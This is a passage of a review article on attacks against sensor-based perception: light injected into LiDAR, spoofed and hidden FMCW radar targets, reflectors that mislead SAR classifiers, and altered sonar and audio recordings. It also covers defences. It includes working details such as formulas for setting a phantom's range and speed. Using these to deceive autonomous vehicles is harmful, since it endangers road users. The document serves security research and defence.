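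Mirrors need no such computation. If a beam bounces off a mirror and hits a car, the echo returns by the same path. The sensor places a point along the original beam, at the total distance travelled, so a phantom of the car appears behind the mirror. The echo is a genuine pulse with correct timing, so the sensor has no false signal to reject. If the deflected beam hits nothing within range, the sensor records no point, and the mirror itself may be missing from the point cloud. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines how such mirrors can be used to deceive autonomous vehicles. Unlike the roof object, a mirror corrupts the points themselves, so it affects any program that uses them.

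### What changed with newer sensors

Until 2023, nearly all evidence on injected light came from the VLP-16, a design from 2016. Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs, including six from a newer generation, and found that earlier work had underestimated the danger to the VLP-16 and overestimated how far the results applied to other LiDARs.

Using better optics and electronics, researchers injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 from 2 to 10 metres away, across more than 80 degrees. This is enough to draw a complete car, so the attacker no longer has to exploit a weakness in the model. It also undermines several defences that look for phantoms that are too sparse or that lack a shadow, the empty region behind a solid object. Each false point replaces the true return on the same beam, so a complete phantom can have a shadow too.

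Earlier studies had also assumed that an attacker could inject any pattern they chose. Sato and colleagues report injection results for seven sensors, and this was possible only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c, which is almost as old, fires two lasers at a time, so false points appear in pairs at equal distances. The newer sensors randomise the timing of their pulses or code them. Manufacturers introduced these features to keep neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, but the features also protect against attackers.

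**Randomised timing** varies the interval between pulses. An attacker can still inject light but cannot predict when the next pulse will leave, and any timing error shifts the injected point along its beam. Sato and colleagues still injected more than 19,000 points on the Livox Horizon, but at random distances. They also tested the effect on detectors by adding simulated injections to recorded driving data. Without randomisation, injecting a false car succeeded against five detectors in 80 to 100 percent of cases. With it, the average success rate was between 16 and 34 percent, depending on the detector.

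These figures probably overstate the defence's effectiveness somewhat. The Helios, one of the sensors, varies its timing by about 5 nanoseconds (one standard deviation), which is 0.75 metres by the paper's formula. The simulations used 1.5 metres and also doubled the errors for the other sensors. More randomness did not always help either, although the paper recommends as much as possible. PointPillars detected the false car in 2 percent of cases with the Helios's scatter but in 60 percent with the most random sensor's. This may be because the test counted any detection that overlapped the intended box at all.

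**Pulse coding** gives each pulse a signature. The Hesai XT32 appears to send pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and to accept an echo only if the gap matches. Since no measurement is exact, the sensor has to allow a small tolerance, and a flood of pulses will sometimes match by chance:

chance of a match = tolerance / interval between the attacker's pulses

up to a maximum of 1. On the XT32, a flood changed only about 100 points. This was excellent protection against removal. In 70 simulated drives at 40 kilometres per hour, with the attack beginning 10 to 20 metres before a stationary car, the vehicle with the coded sensor never crashed. The other sensors tested led to a crash in every run in which the attack began at 18 metres or more.

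Randomised timing has little downside and does not reduce the sensor's range. Coding has a larger downside because eye-safety rules limit the total power. If a sensor sends N pulses per measurement instead of one, each can have only 1/N of the power, and the range falls to roughly 1/√N of what it was. A sensor that reaches 120 metres with one pulse would reach about 60 metres with four. Sato and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss by using wavelengths that the eye tolerates better, but their study included no sensor with such a wavelength. It also left out the proprietary LiDARs on Waymo's robotaxis.

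### Ten points can be enough

The 100 or so points that get through the coding do little to hide a car, because most of the real points remain, but they are often enough to create a false one. When Sato and colleagues reduced a false car to 100 randomly chosen points, the success rate fell by only 3 percent on average.

The number of points a detector needs to report a car depends on its training data. In a comparison of five versions of PointPillars, which have the same design but learned from different datasets, the versions trained on nuScenes and Lyft still reported a car when only 10 of its points remained. Randomised timing also failed to protect these two versions, with average attack success rates of 100 and 90 percent, compared with 16 percent for the version trained on Waymo's data and 10 percent for Apollo's.

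The order was reversed for removal attacks. A model that recognises a car from 10 points is hard to defeat this way because a few true points usually remain, while models that required more points lost the car more easily. Sato and colleagues suggest that the balance between false alarms and missed objects differs by dataset. Lowering the number of points a model requires therefore protects it against removal but makes it easier to fool with false points. The detectors in this study are several years old, so the exact thresholds may not apply to current models, but the conflict should remain as long as models detect objects from the points alone.

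### Tests on a moving vehicle

In tests published before 2025, targets approached at 5 kilometres per hour at most. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on cars travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour on a closed road. A roadside attack device automatically tracked the approaching sensor from about 110 metres away. A person drove the car, and the attack was meant to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

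The later study used the simple flood against the Livox Horizon, which randomises its timing. Against the Hesai AT128, which codes its pulses, it used a new version that sends many more pulses and requires the attacker to know roughly how the sensor scans. In stationary tests, the simple flood had removed at most about 20 percent of the points from the AT128 and the XT32. Within the region it targeted, the new version removed 100 percent of the AT128's points and 96 percent of the XT32's. A third coded sensor was already vulnerable to the simple flood. Coding therefore did not reliably provide the protection seen in the earlier study.

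The road tests are harder to interpret because the detectors sometimes missed the pedestrian even without an attack. The table compares the published success rates at 60 kilometres per hour with the rates of missed detections when there was no attack.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
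| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The attack on the Horizon would clearly have left the car too little room to stop. It hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was about 20 metres away, which is roughly the distance a car at this speed needs to brake, not counting the time to react. On the AT128, the attack worked well at long range but made no difference between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian in about half the frames with or without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the attack device failing to register some of the sensor's scans. Detections in half the frames may be enough for a tracker, so the car might still have noticed the pedestrian in time.

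The researchers successfully injected false points into the VLP-32c, a LiDAR that does not randomise its timing, on a car moving at speed. The ghost wall they created on the road contained about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away.

The researchers also tested a self-driving vehicle running the open-source software Autoware.ai with the same VLP-32c. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car during an attack. In another test, it stopped for a ghost wall. The tests ran at only 5 and 15 kilometres per hour, so they don't show that a self-driving car would crash at 60. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, adds that removing points leads to a collision only if the attack is nearly continuous and LiDAR dominates the vehicle's sensor fusion.

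### What other software inherits

The version of Autoware.ai in this test grouped points that lie close together and treated each group as an obstacle, without using a learned detector. The crash therefore did not depend on a neural network. Once the sensor had lost the points, no later program could use them. A dense ghost wall does not depend on a neural network either. Only the sparse patterns and computed shapes depend on what a particular model has learned.

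False points also affect programs that determine a vehicle's position. These programs compare each new scan with earlier scans or a map and calculate the movement that best aligns them. If enough points are false, the best alignment is wrong and the estimated position drifts. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first such attack on a real robot over a long distance, guided by a score that measures how vulnerable the alignment is. Places with many distinctive features used to offer some protection, presumably because the true points outweighed the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this protection in city streets and indoors by using false points that move from scan to scan.

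Recognising an attack is easier than recovering the scene. A flood leaves an obvious patch of random points, and Sato and colleagues expect a simple measure of disorder to detect it, after which the vehicle could at least slow down. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the point cloud no longer contains the information needed to separate true returns from false ones. It therefore uses the full record of light received over time, which the sensor normally reduces to a single delay. For positioning, Nagata and colleagues use the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser does not affect. If the LiDAR shows movement that these sensors did not register, their system recognises the attack and limits the drift.

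## False echoes in radar and added reflectors in radar images

A car radar, like LiDAR, works out distance from the time an echo takes to return, so a false signal that arrives at the right moment can appear as an object. Radar also measures speed directly, which attackers can fake and defenders can use as a further check. For synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images of the ground, most researchers have instead studied attacks in which someone places metal reflectors on or beside a vehicle so that a model misidentifies it.

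### Range from frequency, speed from phase

Each frequency sweep of a car radar is a chirp, and the rate at which its frequency rises is the slope. When the radar multiplies the echo by the outgoing wave, the result is a tone at the difference between their frequencies, the beat frequency:

beat frequency = 2 × range × chirp slope / speed of light

The echo from a car 15 metres away takes 100 nanoseconds to return. With a slope of 30 megahertz per microsecond, the outgoing frequency rises by 3 megahertz in that time, so the beat frequency is 3 megahertz. At 30 metres it would be 6 megahertz.

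Speed barely affects the beat frequency from one chirp to the next. If the car approaches at 10 metres per second and a new chirp starts every 20 microseconds, the car moves 0.2 millimetres between chirps, which changes the beat frequency by 40 hertz out of 3 million. The phase, meaning the point in its cycle at which the tone starts, is far more sensitive. At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is only 3.9 millimetres, so the same movement shifts the phase by 37 degrees. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, give the relation as

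speed = wavelength × phase shift / (4π × time between chirps)

with the phase shift in radians. (FMCW stands for frequency-modulated continuous wave, the technical name for this kind of radar.) The radar measures the phase over a whole frame of chirps, often 256, and produces a chart of echo strength by range and speed. Software keeps the cells that stand out from their surroundings and groups neighbouring ones into objects. A learned model may come after this, but most published attacks on car radar target the earlier steps.

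### A phantom with a believable speed

An attacker who sends a slightly delayed copy of the radar's chirp produces the same kind of tone as a real echo, and extra delay makes the phantom appear farther away. Changing the copy's frequency also moves the phantom, because the radar calculates distance only from the difference in frequency between the chirp it sends and the signal it receives. With the chirp slope in the example, raising the copy's frequency by 1 megahertz brings the phantom 5 metres closer. A LiDAR that times single pulses is not vulnerable to this frequency change.

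The copy must have the same slope as the radar's chirp, or the difference in frequency drifts during the chirp and the echo smears over many ranges. It must also arrive at the right time. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, note that modern car radars filter out beat frequencies above 10 to 20 megahertz. With a limit of 15 megahertz and the same slope as before, the copy has to arrive within about half a microsecond of when the radar sends its own chirp. To fake a speed, the attacker also shifts the phase of each successive chirp by the amount the formula gives for that speed. Delay and phase are independent, so the attacker can choose range and speed separately.

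Early attacks did not control the phase. In *Who is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) created false obstacles and moved real ones on the radar of a self-driving test car, causing the car to make dangerous driving decisions. They faked a false obstacle's speed by changing its distance over time. Komissarov and Wool point out that a radar can detect this by simply comparing the change in distance with the speed it measures from the phase, since the two do not match.

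Komissarov and Wool controlled both the false range and the false speed. In one scenario, the radar recorded a car 60 metres ahead that braked at 10 metres per second squared and reached a distance of zero after about 3.5 seconds. In the other, the car ahead appeared to accelerate away, which might lead the victim to speed up. They ran each scenario 15 times, and the false range and speed were consistent with each other throughout. However, this was a bench test in which two radios exchanged signals through cables at 1 gigahertz, far below the frequencies of car radars, and the attacker knew the radar's settings. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 gigahertz, which were the first as far as its researchers knew. These attacks included moving phantoms and phantoms at chosen angles.

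### Attacking an unknown radar

In a 2024 paper at the NDSS security conference, Hunt and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the radar's settings. Their system listens to about six frames, which takes less than a fifth of a second at the frame rate they simulated. It estimates the slope and spacing of the chirps and predicts when the next frame will begin. The prediction must be precise because an error of 20 nanoseconds moves the phantom by 3 metres.

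In simulations of two typical car radars, more than 90 percent of the attacked frames contained a successful phantom, and 90 percent of those phantoms were within 1.3 metres of the intended distance. Roughly four in five attacked frames met both conditions. A few phantoms missed by a wide margin, which raised the average error to 1.5 metres for one radar and 4.3 metres for the other.

The physical prototype was much cruder. It ran at 1.5 gigahertz instead of 77, and 90 percent of its phantoms were within about 10 metres of the intended distance. In one road test, the attacker's car drove away from the victim with the prototype in its boot, while the victim's radar showed the car approaching.

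The low frequency makes the task easier. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, argue that tracking a car radar is difficult, especially with off-the-shelf radar equipment, because the car radar's chirps sweep quickly and movement strongly shifts their frequency. This shift is proportional to the frequency, so it was about 50 times smaller for the MadRadar prototype than it would be at 77 gigahertz. Graff and Humphreys tested their tracking method only in simulation. The published results therefore make an attack on an unknown car radar plausible, but Hunt and colleagues did not demonstrate one at full scale. In 2026, Khan and colleagues still listed limited real-world testing among the gaps in research on attacks against vehicle perception.

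These attacks all predate 2025, but they exploit how the radar processes its signals, so better learned models alone would not make them obsolete. The problem is not limited to cars. In Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, Miroslav Pajic, one of the MadRadar researchers, recommends radar for affordable drones that have to explore dark places.

### Hiding a car by adding signal

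An attacker cannot easily cancel a real echo, but can make the radar ignore it. Noise varies from place to place, so radars do not use one fixed threshold. Many compare each cell of the range-speed chart with the cells around it:

threshold = constant × average strength of the neighbouring cells

Engineers call this a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, because the threshold rises with the noise to limit false detections. Suppose the constant is 5, the noise has a strength of 2, and a car's echo has a strength of 50. The threshold is 10, so the radar detects the car. If an attacker adds a blurred false echo that raises the neighbouring cells to 30 and the car's cell to 80, the threshold rises to 150, and the radar discards the car's cell even though it is stronger than before.

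Hunt and colleagues used this method in MadRadar, and combined it with a phantom to make a car appear to move from one place to another. They describe theirs as the first attack to remove objects from a radar's output, although *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* had already reported using noise to remove physical objects. In a test with the prototype, a stationary radar lost a car that was driving away from it as soon as the attack began, when the car was 50 metres away.

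In the simulations, with the attacker 75 metres away, the radars' chance of detecting a target fell steeply beyond about 25 metres. Closer than that, the target's own echo was stronger than the attacker's signal, so a hidden car could reappear at about 25 metres. That is not much more than the roughly 20 metres a car needs to brake from 60 kilometres per hour. The distance at which the car reappears depends on the simulated power levels.

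A learned model that receives only the point cloud cannot find the hidden car, but one that works on the full range-speed data would still receive the blurred echo. Hunt and colleagues describe this echo as easy to identify in the chart, but they expected an algorithm that detects it to require a lot of computation, and they knew of no commercial system that used one.

### Reflectors, absorbers and an air-launched decoy

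An attacker can also alter what a radar records without transmitting anything. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) treats these passive attacks separately. They use reflective surfaces to strengthen or redirect an echo, or absorbing materials to weaken it. A passive object returns the radar's own signal, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate the radar's timing, but has less control. Hunt and colleagues argue that patches cannot change a phantom's position while in use, and that each patch must be designed for a particular goal, radar and setting. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* also describes mmSpoof, which falls between passive attacks and those that transmit a signal. It uses an active reflect array, which can modify the signal it returns.

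Long before anyone computed inputs against learned models, militaries built decoys that imitate an aircraft's echo. One example is the American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a small jet-powered craft that first flew in 1999. According to BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*, a technology news article, it captures a radar's pulses, alters them and sends them back. Its internal design is secret, so BGR relies on a Boeing patent for the underlying technology, which imitates three properties of a real echo:

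- **Length.** A large aircraft reflects from its nose, wings and tail at slightly different times. For one 15 metres long, seen from the front, the echoes can be spread over 100 nanoseconds. The decoy returns several delayed copies to imitate this.
- **Engines.** The spinning blades of a jet engine chop up the echo in a characteristic way, and the decoy adds a similar modulation.
- **Fluctuation.** The strength and polarisation of an aircraft's echo change as it turns, because different parts of its skin face the radar. The decoy varies its signal to match.

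The decoy's designers copied features by which radars identify aircraft. They did not compute its signal against a learned model, so it is not an adversarial input. A learned classifier that relies on the same features would probably also mistake the decoy for an aircraft. There is no public information on how closely the real device imitates an aircraft. BGR presents it as highly effective but gives no test results.

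The decoy also has a simpler task than someone who spoofs a car radar, because it flies where the false aircraft is supposed to be and so its signal comes from the right direction. Hunt and colleagues had to assume that their attacker was in the direction of the phantom, and left false angles to future work.

### What randomised chirps and plausibility checks can catch

A radar can vary its chirps in ways that an attacker cannot predict. Komissarov and Wool suggest giving each chirp a random phase, which the radar knows and can subtract from true echoes. An attacker who generates their own chirps cannot match these phases, so the phantom no longer has a consistent speed. Random frequency changes make it hard for an attacker to synchronise with the radar. Both methods require extra hardware, and random phases add errors to an already noisy measurement. The evidence Komissarov and Wool cite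 for frequency randomisation comes from numerical simulations. In 2023, Hunt and colleagues knew of no commercial millimetre-wave radar that randomised its chirps and frames for each measurement.

They tried a simple version on their prototype, in which the victim radar started each frame at a slightly random time, with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond (equivalent to 150 metres of range). This prevented the attacker from placing phantoms accurately. However, the attacker's system could detect the randomisation and switch to a false echo blurred over about 1,000 metres of range, which still hid the real car. A blur this wide should be easier to notice than a local one, but they did not test an alarm for it. Randomised timing had a similar effect on LiDAR, where it disrupted precise injection but not flooding.

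Randomising the phase of a radar's signal does not help against a device that returns that signal, such as a passive reflector or a decoy that copies each pulse, because the random phase comes back with it. Randomising the slope of the radar's frequency sweep can disrupt a reflector that shifts the signal's frequency, because the same shift then corresponds to a different range each time the slope changes.

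Physical plausibility checks test whether a radar's measurements contradict each other. If a phantom moves from 60 to 59 metres in a tenth of a second, its phase should indicate a speed of 10 metres per second. A coherent phantom like Komissarov and Wool's passes this check because the attacker has calculated both range and speed from the same motion. Sun and colleagues proposed two detection methods and report very high accuracy against the spoofing in their study.

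A radar can also check signal strength, because a false signal travels only one way and can easily be much stronger than an echo. Komissarov and Wool's attacker also needs the first few chirps for synchronisation, so the radar receives a few weak chirps followed by many strong ones. They warn that weather and fading can also change the strength of real echoes, so an alarm based on this pattern may be unreliable. MadRadar would probably avoid the alarm anyway, because it predicts the start of the frame and adjusts its power to the phantom's distance. Camera or LiDAR data could contradict the radar, but in bad weather the radar may be the only sensor that still works well.

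### Learned classifiers of radar points

None of these experiments shows how a learned classifier would label the false echo. Komissarov and Wool measured range and speed, and Hunt and colleagues measured whether the radar's conventional software reported an object. Even if that software reports a false echo as an object, a learned classifier might not label it a car.

Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, studied the model itself. A single radar frame contains few points, so they combined the points from several frames and trained a network called R-PointNet to identify the type of object. The network also uses features specific to radar. They then adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard white-box method that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. In outline, it solves

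minimise over δ: |δ|² + k × max(0, m(x + δ))

where x is the original set of points and δ the change to it. The margin m is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and k sets how much weight the attacker gives to deceiving the model. Once m falls below zero, the label is wrong and only the size of the change still counts.

Hadad and colleagues greatly reduced the accuracy of a radar classifier by making changes to recorded point clouds that were too small to distinguish from the original data. Radar classifiers thus share a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. But these changes were made after the radar had recorded the data. To produce them from outside, an attacker would have to add points at exact positions or move particular points by exact amounts. Even in simulation, MadRadar's phantoms were often about a metre off, which is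 accurate enough to fake a car but probably not to reproduce such precise changes.

### From pixels to reflectors

SAR images pose the same problem of turning a computed change into a physical one, since nobody on the ground can adjust individual pixels. The radar's processor computes each pixel from echoes collected along the flight path, so a small reflector appears as a bright blob whose shape depends on the radar. A reflector also can't brighten every part of the image. A vehicle casts a radar shadow, a region that returns almost no signal, and Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) note in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that a reflector placed there would barely be visible.

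Researchers therefore restrict themselves to changes that a few reflectors could produce, and use a scattering model to predict how these would look. For a single point-like reflector at position (x, y), the model reduces to

E(f₁, f₂) = A × exp(−j × 4π × (x × f₁ + y × f₂) / c)

Here E is the returned signal, A its strength, j the imaginary unit and c the speed of light, while f₁ and f₂ are the components of the radar's frequency along two directions on the ground. The reflector's position affects only the phase. The program adds the signals of all the reflectors, and an inverse Fourier transform turns the sum into an image with a bright spot at each reflector's position. The full model has seven parameters per reflector, including its length, its orientation and how its strength varies with frequency and viewing direction. The attacker adds the resulting image to that of the vehicle and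 adjusts the parameters until the classifier makes a mistake.

Ye and colleagues also required the reflectors to be on the vehicle, where the radar can reach them and where they would move along with it. They maximised

error of the classifier + λ × average position score

where the position score is highest on the vehicle and falls off quickly outside it. They tested one to three reflectors against nine classifiers, using 100 images that all nine had identified correctly. The images came from MSTAR, a collection of SAR images of ten types of mostly military vehicle that two American defence research agencies produced in the 1990s.

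The method had significantly higher success rates than an earlier one without a position score. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers deleted every reflector that was not on the vehicle before scoring the results, and the earlier method did not restrict reflectors to the vehicle. The comparison therefore mainly shows that an attack loses much of its effect if its design ignores where reflectors can go. Ye and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on stationary vehicles seen from fixed directions. Later work has kept the basic approach and concentrated on the viewing direction.

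### SAIPAS and the unknown viewing direction

The radar's direction matters because most of a vehicle's strong echoes come from the side facing the radar. These studies usually use corner reflectors, made of three plates at right angles, which also return a strong signal only over about 90 degrees of horizontal direction. An arrangement that misleads a classifier when the radar is to the north may be almost invisible to a radar to the south. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew where the radar would be and could point every reflector at it.

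Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, removed this assumption. The name is short for Simulated Aspect-angle-Invariant Physical Adversarial SAR attack, where the aspect angle is the direction from which the radar views the scene. They choose the positions and orientations of the reflectors, together called Θ, so as to

maximise over Θ: average over views n of loss( vehicleₙ + reflectorsₙ(Θ) )

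where vehicleₙ is the image of the vehicle from direction n, reflectorsₙ(Θ) is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction, and the loss measures the classifier's error. This is the same idea as expectation over transformation, the method that makes printed patterns work under varied conditions, with real radar images from many directions in place of random changes to a photograph. The simulation follows 15 paths by which a wave can bounce off one, two or all three plates of a corner reflector, and then processes the signal as a SAR system would.

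The attack mainly targeted AConvNet, a network designed for SAR images that correctly identified 99.6 percent of the test images when no reflectors were added. The fooling rate is the share of these initially correct classifications that become wrong after the reflectors are added, averaged over the ten vehicle types.

| Number of reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the direction | Placement | Fooling rate |
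|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Random | 7.4% |
| 3 | None | Computed | 40.7% |
| 4 | None | Computed | 69.1% |
| 8 | None | Computed | 82.2% |
| 1 | To within 45 degrees | Computed | 47.3% |
| 1 | Exact | Computed | Up to 99.2% |

The last row describes the situation that earlier studies assumed, and Lemeire and colleagues tested it on the same image for which they had computed the position. The difference between this figure and the others suggests that high success rates from a single known direction are weak evidence of success against a radar that may approach from any direction. It also suggests that giving a classifier images from several directions could be a defence, because the classifier would have several chances to identify the vehicle, though its mistakes may not be independent.

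The random arrangement is an important control because bright spots might confuse a classifier wherever they are. Lemeire and colleagues conclude from its low rate of 7.4 percent that the attack exploits weaknesses of the model. The control was not quite fair, because they randomised the reflectors' tilt, although they kept them facing four different quarters. If they drew the tilt evenly from the whole permitted range, then by their own visibility formula about four in ten reflectors would have been out of sight in the shallow views that make up most of the data. Even twice the measured rate would be far below 69.1 percent, so the conclusion holds. When they fixed all the orientations and computed only the positions, the rate was 59.8 percent, so most of the effect comes from where the reflectors are.

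Lemeire and colleagues also tested whether arrangements computed against one model would mislead others, using AConvNet and four general image classifiers. Arrangements computed against AConvNet misled AlexNet in 76.9 percent of cases, more often than they misled AConvNet itself. Those computed against the other models usually worked less well on a different model, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to mislead.

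### How much the simulated rates can show

All the MSTAR images that Lemeire and colleagues used for each vehicle type show the same scene from different directions. They computed the reflectors' positions from some views and tested them on others, so the results apply to new viewing directions but not to new vehicles or surroundings. The classifiers also learned from these scenes, and most of the images in the attack tests were in their training data. It is unclear whether a model with more varied training would be as easy to mislead.

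The claim that the attack works from any direction has better support for horizontal angles than for vertical ones, because the dataset shows seven of the ten vehicle types from only two vertical angles, 2 degrees apart.

The rates also depend on how bright the reflectors are assumed to be. MSTAR stores brightness on a relative scale, so the researchers could not calculate how strong a reflector would look next to a vehicle, and they set its peak to half the average peak brightness of the vehicles. A dimmer reflector would presumably have less effect. Their simulation also leaves out waves that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. It ignores that the vehicle can block the view of a reflector, so it may overstate how many directions the arrangement covers. Some computed positions might be impractical, for instance because a reflector would obstruct a moving part. If the vehicle moves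 relative to its surroundings, someone has to realign the reflectors.

A test flight with real reflectors would answer several of these questions. Lemeire and colleagues first published SAIPAS in November 2025, and in their October 2026 revision they still state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. From the context, they mean adversarial attacks on learned recognition, since reflectors have long been used as ordinary radar decoys. Their statement is the best available evidence that this has not changed in 2026, but it covers only published research, not secret military trials.

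## Misleading sonar and microphone-based detectors

Microphones and passive sonar send out no pulse for an attacker to imitate, so anyone with a loudspeaker can play them a false sound. Controlling what they record is harder because sound bounces off walls, mixes with other noise and reaches each microphone at a different time. Researchers who attack learned sound detectors have mostly avoided this by digitally altering recordings, spectrograms or sonar images.

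### From sound to a label

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a series of numbers, often 16,000 or more per second. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical way to prepare these numbers for a model. A program cuts the series into overlapping frames of 1,024 numbers, each about 32 milliseconds long, and measures each frame's energy at each frequency. It then combines the frequencies into 64 bands. One second of sound becomes a grid of 64 by about 62 values, called a spectrogram, which a neural network can process much like an image. A sound-event classifier gives the whole clip one label, such as "gunshot". A sound-event detector also reports when each sound starts and ends, even if several overlap.

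Passive sonar does the same with underwater microphones. A ship's propeller makes a broad hiss whose loudness rises and falls as the blades turn. A four-bladed propeller turning twice per second produces eight pulses per second, and this rhythm helps identify the ship. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) describes a classifier that extracts a chart of the pulsing frequencies, called a DEMON spectrum, and passes it to a convolutional network that outputs the type of target.

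Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, so an echo that returns after a tenth of a second comes from 75 metres away. Side-scan sonar, which underwater robots often carry, records echoes from the seabed on both sides of the vehicle and builds an image line by line as the vehicle moves. An object on the seabed typically appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it. According to a survey by Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024), *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, low frequencies reach further and high frequencies show more detail, so sonars operating at different frequencies can produce quite different images of the same object.

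### Noisemakers and bubbles

Navies were deceiving sonar long before anyone trained neural networks on sonar data. During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers called Foxers to attract German torpedoes that homed in on propeller noise. The US Navy's Nixie, a later towed decoy, imitates the sound of a ship. To counter active sonar, German submarines released a device called Bold, which produced a cloud of bubbles that returned an echo. But a bubble cloud hardly moves, so its echo lacks the change in pitch that a moving submarine would cause.

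All of these are classical decoys, like the air-launched one that imitates an aircraft's radar echo. A learned classifier that relies on the rhythm of a propeller would probably accept a decoy that copies this rhythm well, but might reject a noisemaker that is merely loud. Sonar can also make errors without a decoy. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a review, notes that bubbles from ship wakes and marine life create false targets and acoustic shadows, while sharp changes in water temperature bend the path of sound and cause location errors.

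### Gunshots relabelled in a file

Early attacks on sound-event classifiers established the methods for later ones. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) tried to make threatening sounds pass for harmless ones. They used particle swarm optimisation, a trial-and-error search that others later used for thermal patterns, so they needed only the model's confidence scores. For each of three datasets, they picked 150 pairs of a threatening sound and a harmless label, such as a gunshot and "dog bark", and attacked three models. Between 80 and 93 percent of attempts produced the chosen label.

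Researchers measure how loud the added sound is by the signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power of the original sound / power of the added sound)

At a ratio of 20 decibels, the added sound has 1 percent of the original's power, or 10 percent of its amplitude. In one of the gunshot examples, the ratio was 17.55 decibels, so the added sound had 13 percent of the gunshot's amplitude. This is easy to set in a file, but a loudspeaker would have to be very loud to achieve it next to a real gun. Du and colleagues write that people would still hear a gunshot, but the listening test they report used spoken commands. They fed the files directly to the models and left tests of sound played through the air to future work.

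Subramanian and colleagues compared four ways of changing a recording, using 246 clips and five models. One of the four, white noise, was a control.

| Method | Share of labels changed | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 21% | 20 dB |
| Fast gradient sign method | 31% | 20 dB |
| DeepFool | almost 100% | above 40 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner | almost 100% | above 40 dB |

White noise at 20 decibels changed a fifth of the labels in the control, so the fast gradient sign method added only 10 percentage points. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which both search for a very small change, almost always succeeded with added sound that had less than a ten-thousandth of the original's power. Du and colleagues allowed added sound about as strong as the white noise, or stronger, but they wanted a particular label, which random noise would rarely have produced.

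Subramanian and colleagues found that each model was vulnerable to attacks computed against it. When they tried the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples on the other models, at most 9.96 percent worked for any pair. The abstract's claim that the attacks are very effective across the different models is therefore true only when each model is tested with attacks computed against it. Four of the models used spectrograms and one used raw audio. Examples computed against the four spectrogram models almost never misled the raw-audio model.

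### Editing one sound among several

Work since then has moved on to detectors that follow several sounds at once. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, insert or delete one sound while leaving the rest of the detector's output alone. This matters because an attack that removes breaking glass but also produces an impossible mixture of other sounds could make an operator suspicious. With full access to the model, they choose a change δ to the recording x so as to

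minimise over δ: error in the target region + α × change in the rest of the output

where no value in the recording may change by more than a set limit. The target region is the sound they want to edit, over the few seconds they want to edit it, and α sets how much weight the rest of the output receives.

In a test on 1,000 clips with three-second edits, the attack success rate was 81.81 percent on an older detector, CRNN, and 91.77 percent on a newer one, ATST-SED. This rate is the share of short time frames, not of whole attacks, that succeeded. If an attacker tries to delete three seconds of a door being forced from the detector's output, a rate of 81.81 percent leaves about half a second of it on average. Whether that sets off an alarm depends on how the rest of the system treats short detections.

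The paper's headline figures, an "editing precision" of 94.56 percent on CRNN and 99.11 percent on ATST-SED, are an even weaker measure of success. Editing precision is the share of all outputs that end up as the attacker wants, including those meant to stay the same. The published rates imply that the target region made up only about 2 percent of the outputs for CRNN and 3 percent for ATST-SED. An attack that changed nothing would therefore score about 98 percent on CRNN, more than the real attack did.

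Su and colleagues also conclude that the older detector, CRNN, is more robust, but the two success rates are not a fair comparison of the models. They allowed changes two and a half times as large on the newer detector, where the added sound had over 4 percent of the original's power, compared with 1 percent on CRNN.

One simple defence, reducing a recording's sampling rate, which removes high frequencies, lowered the attack's success rate on ATST-SED from 91.77 to 50.85 percent, but only to 72.01 percent on CRNN. Another, adding random noise, barely helped on CRNN. The attack was not designed to overcome these defences, so an attacker who knew of them could probably do better, as with printed patterns. Like the 2019 experiments, this one altered recordings in files.

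### What the sound has to survive

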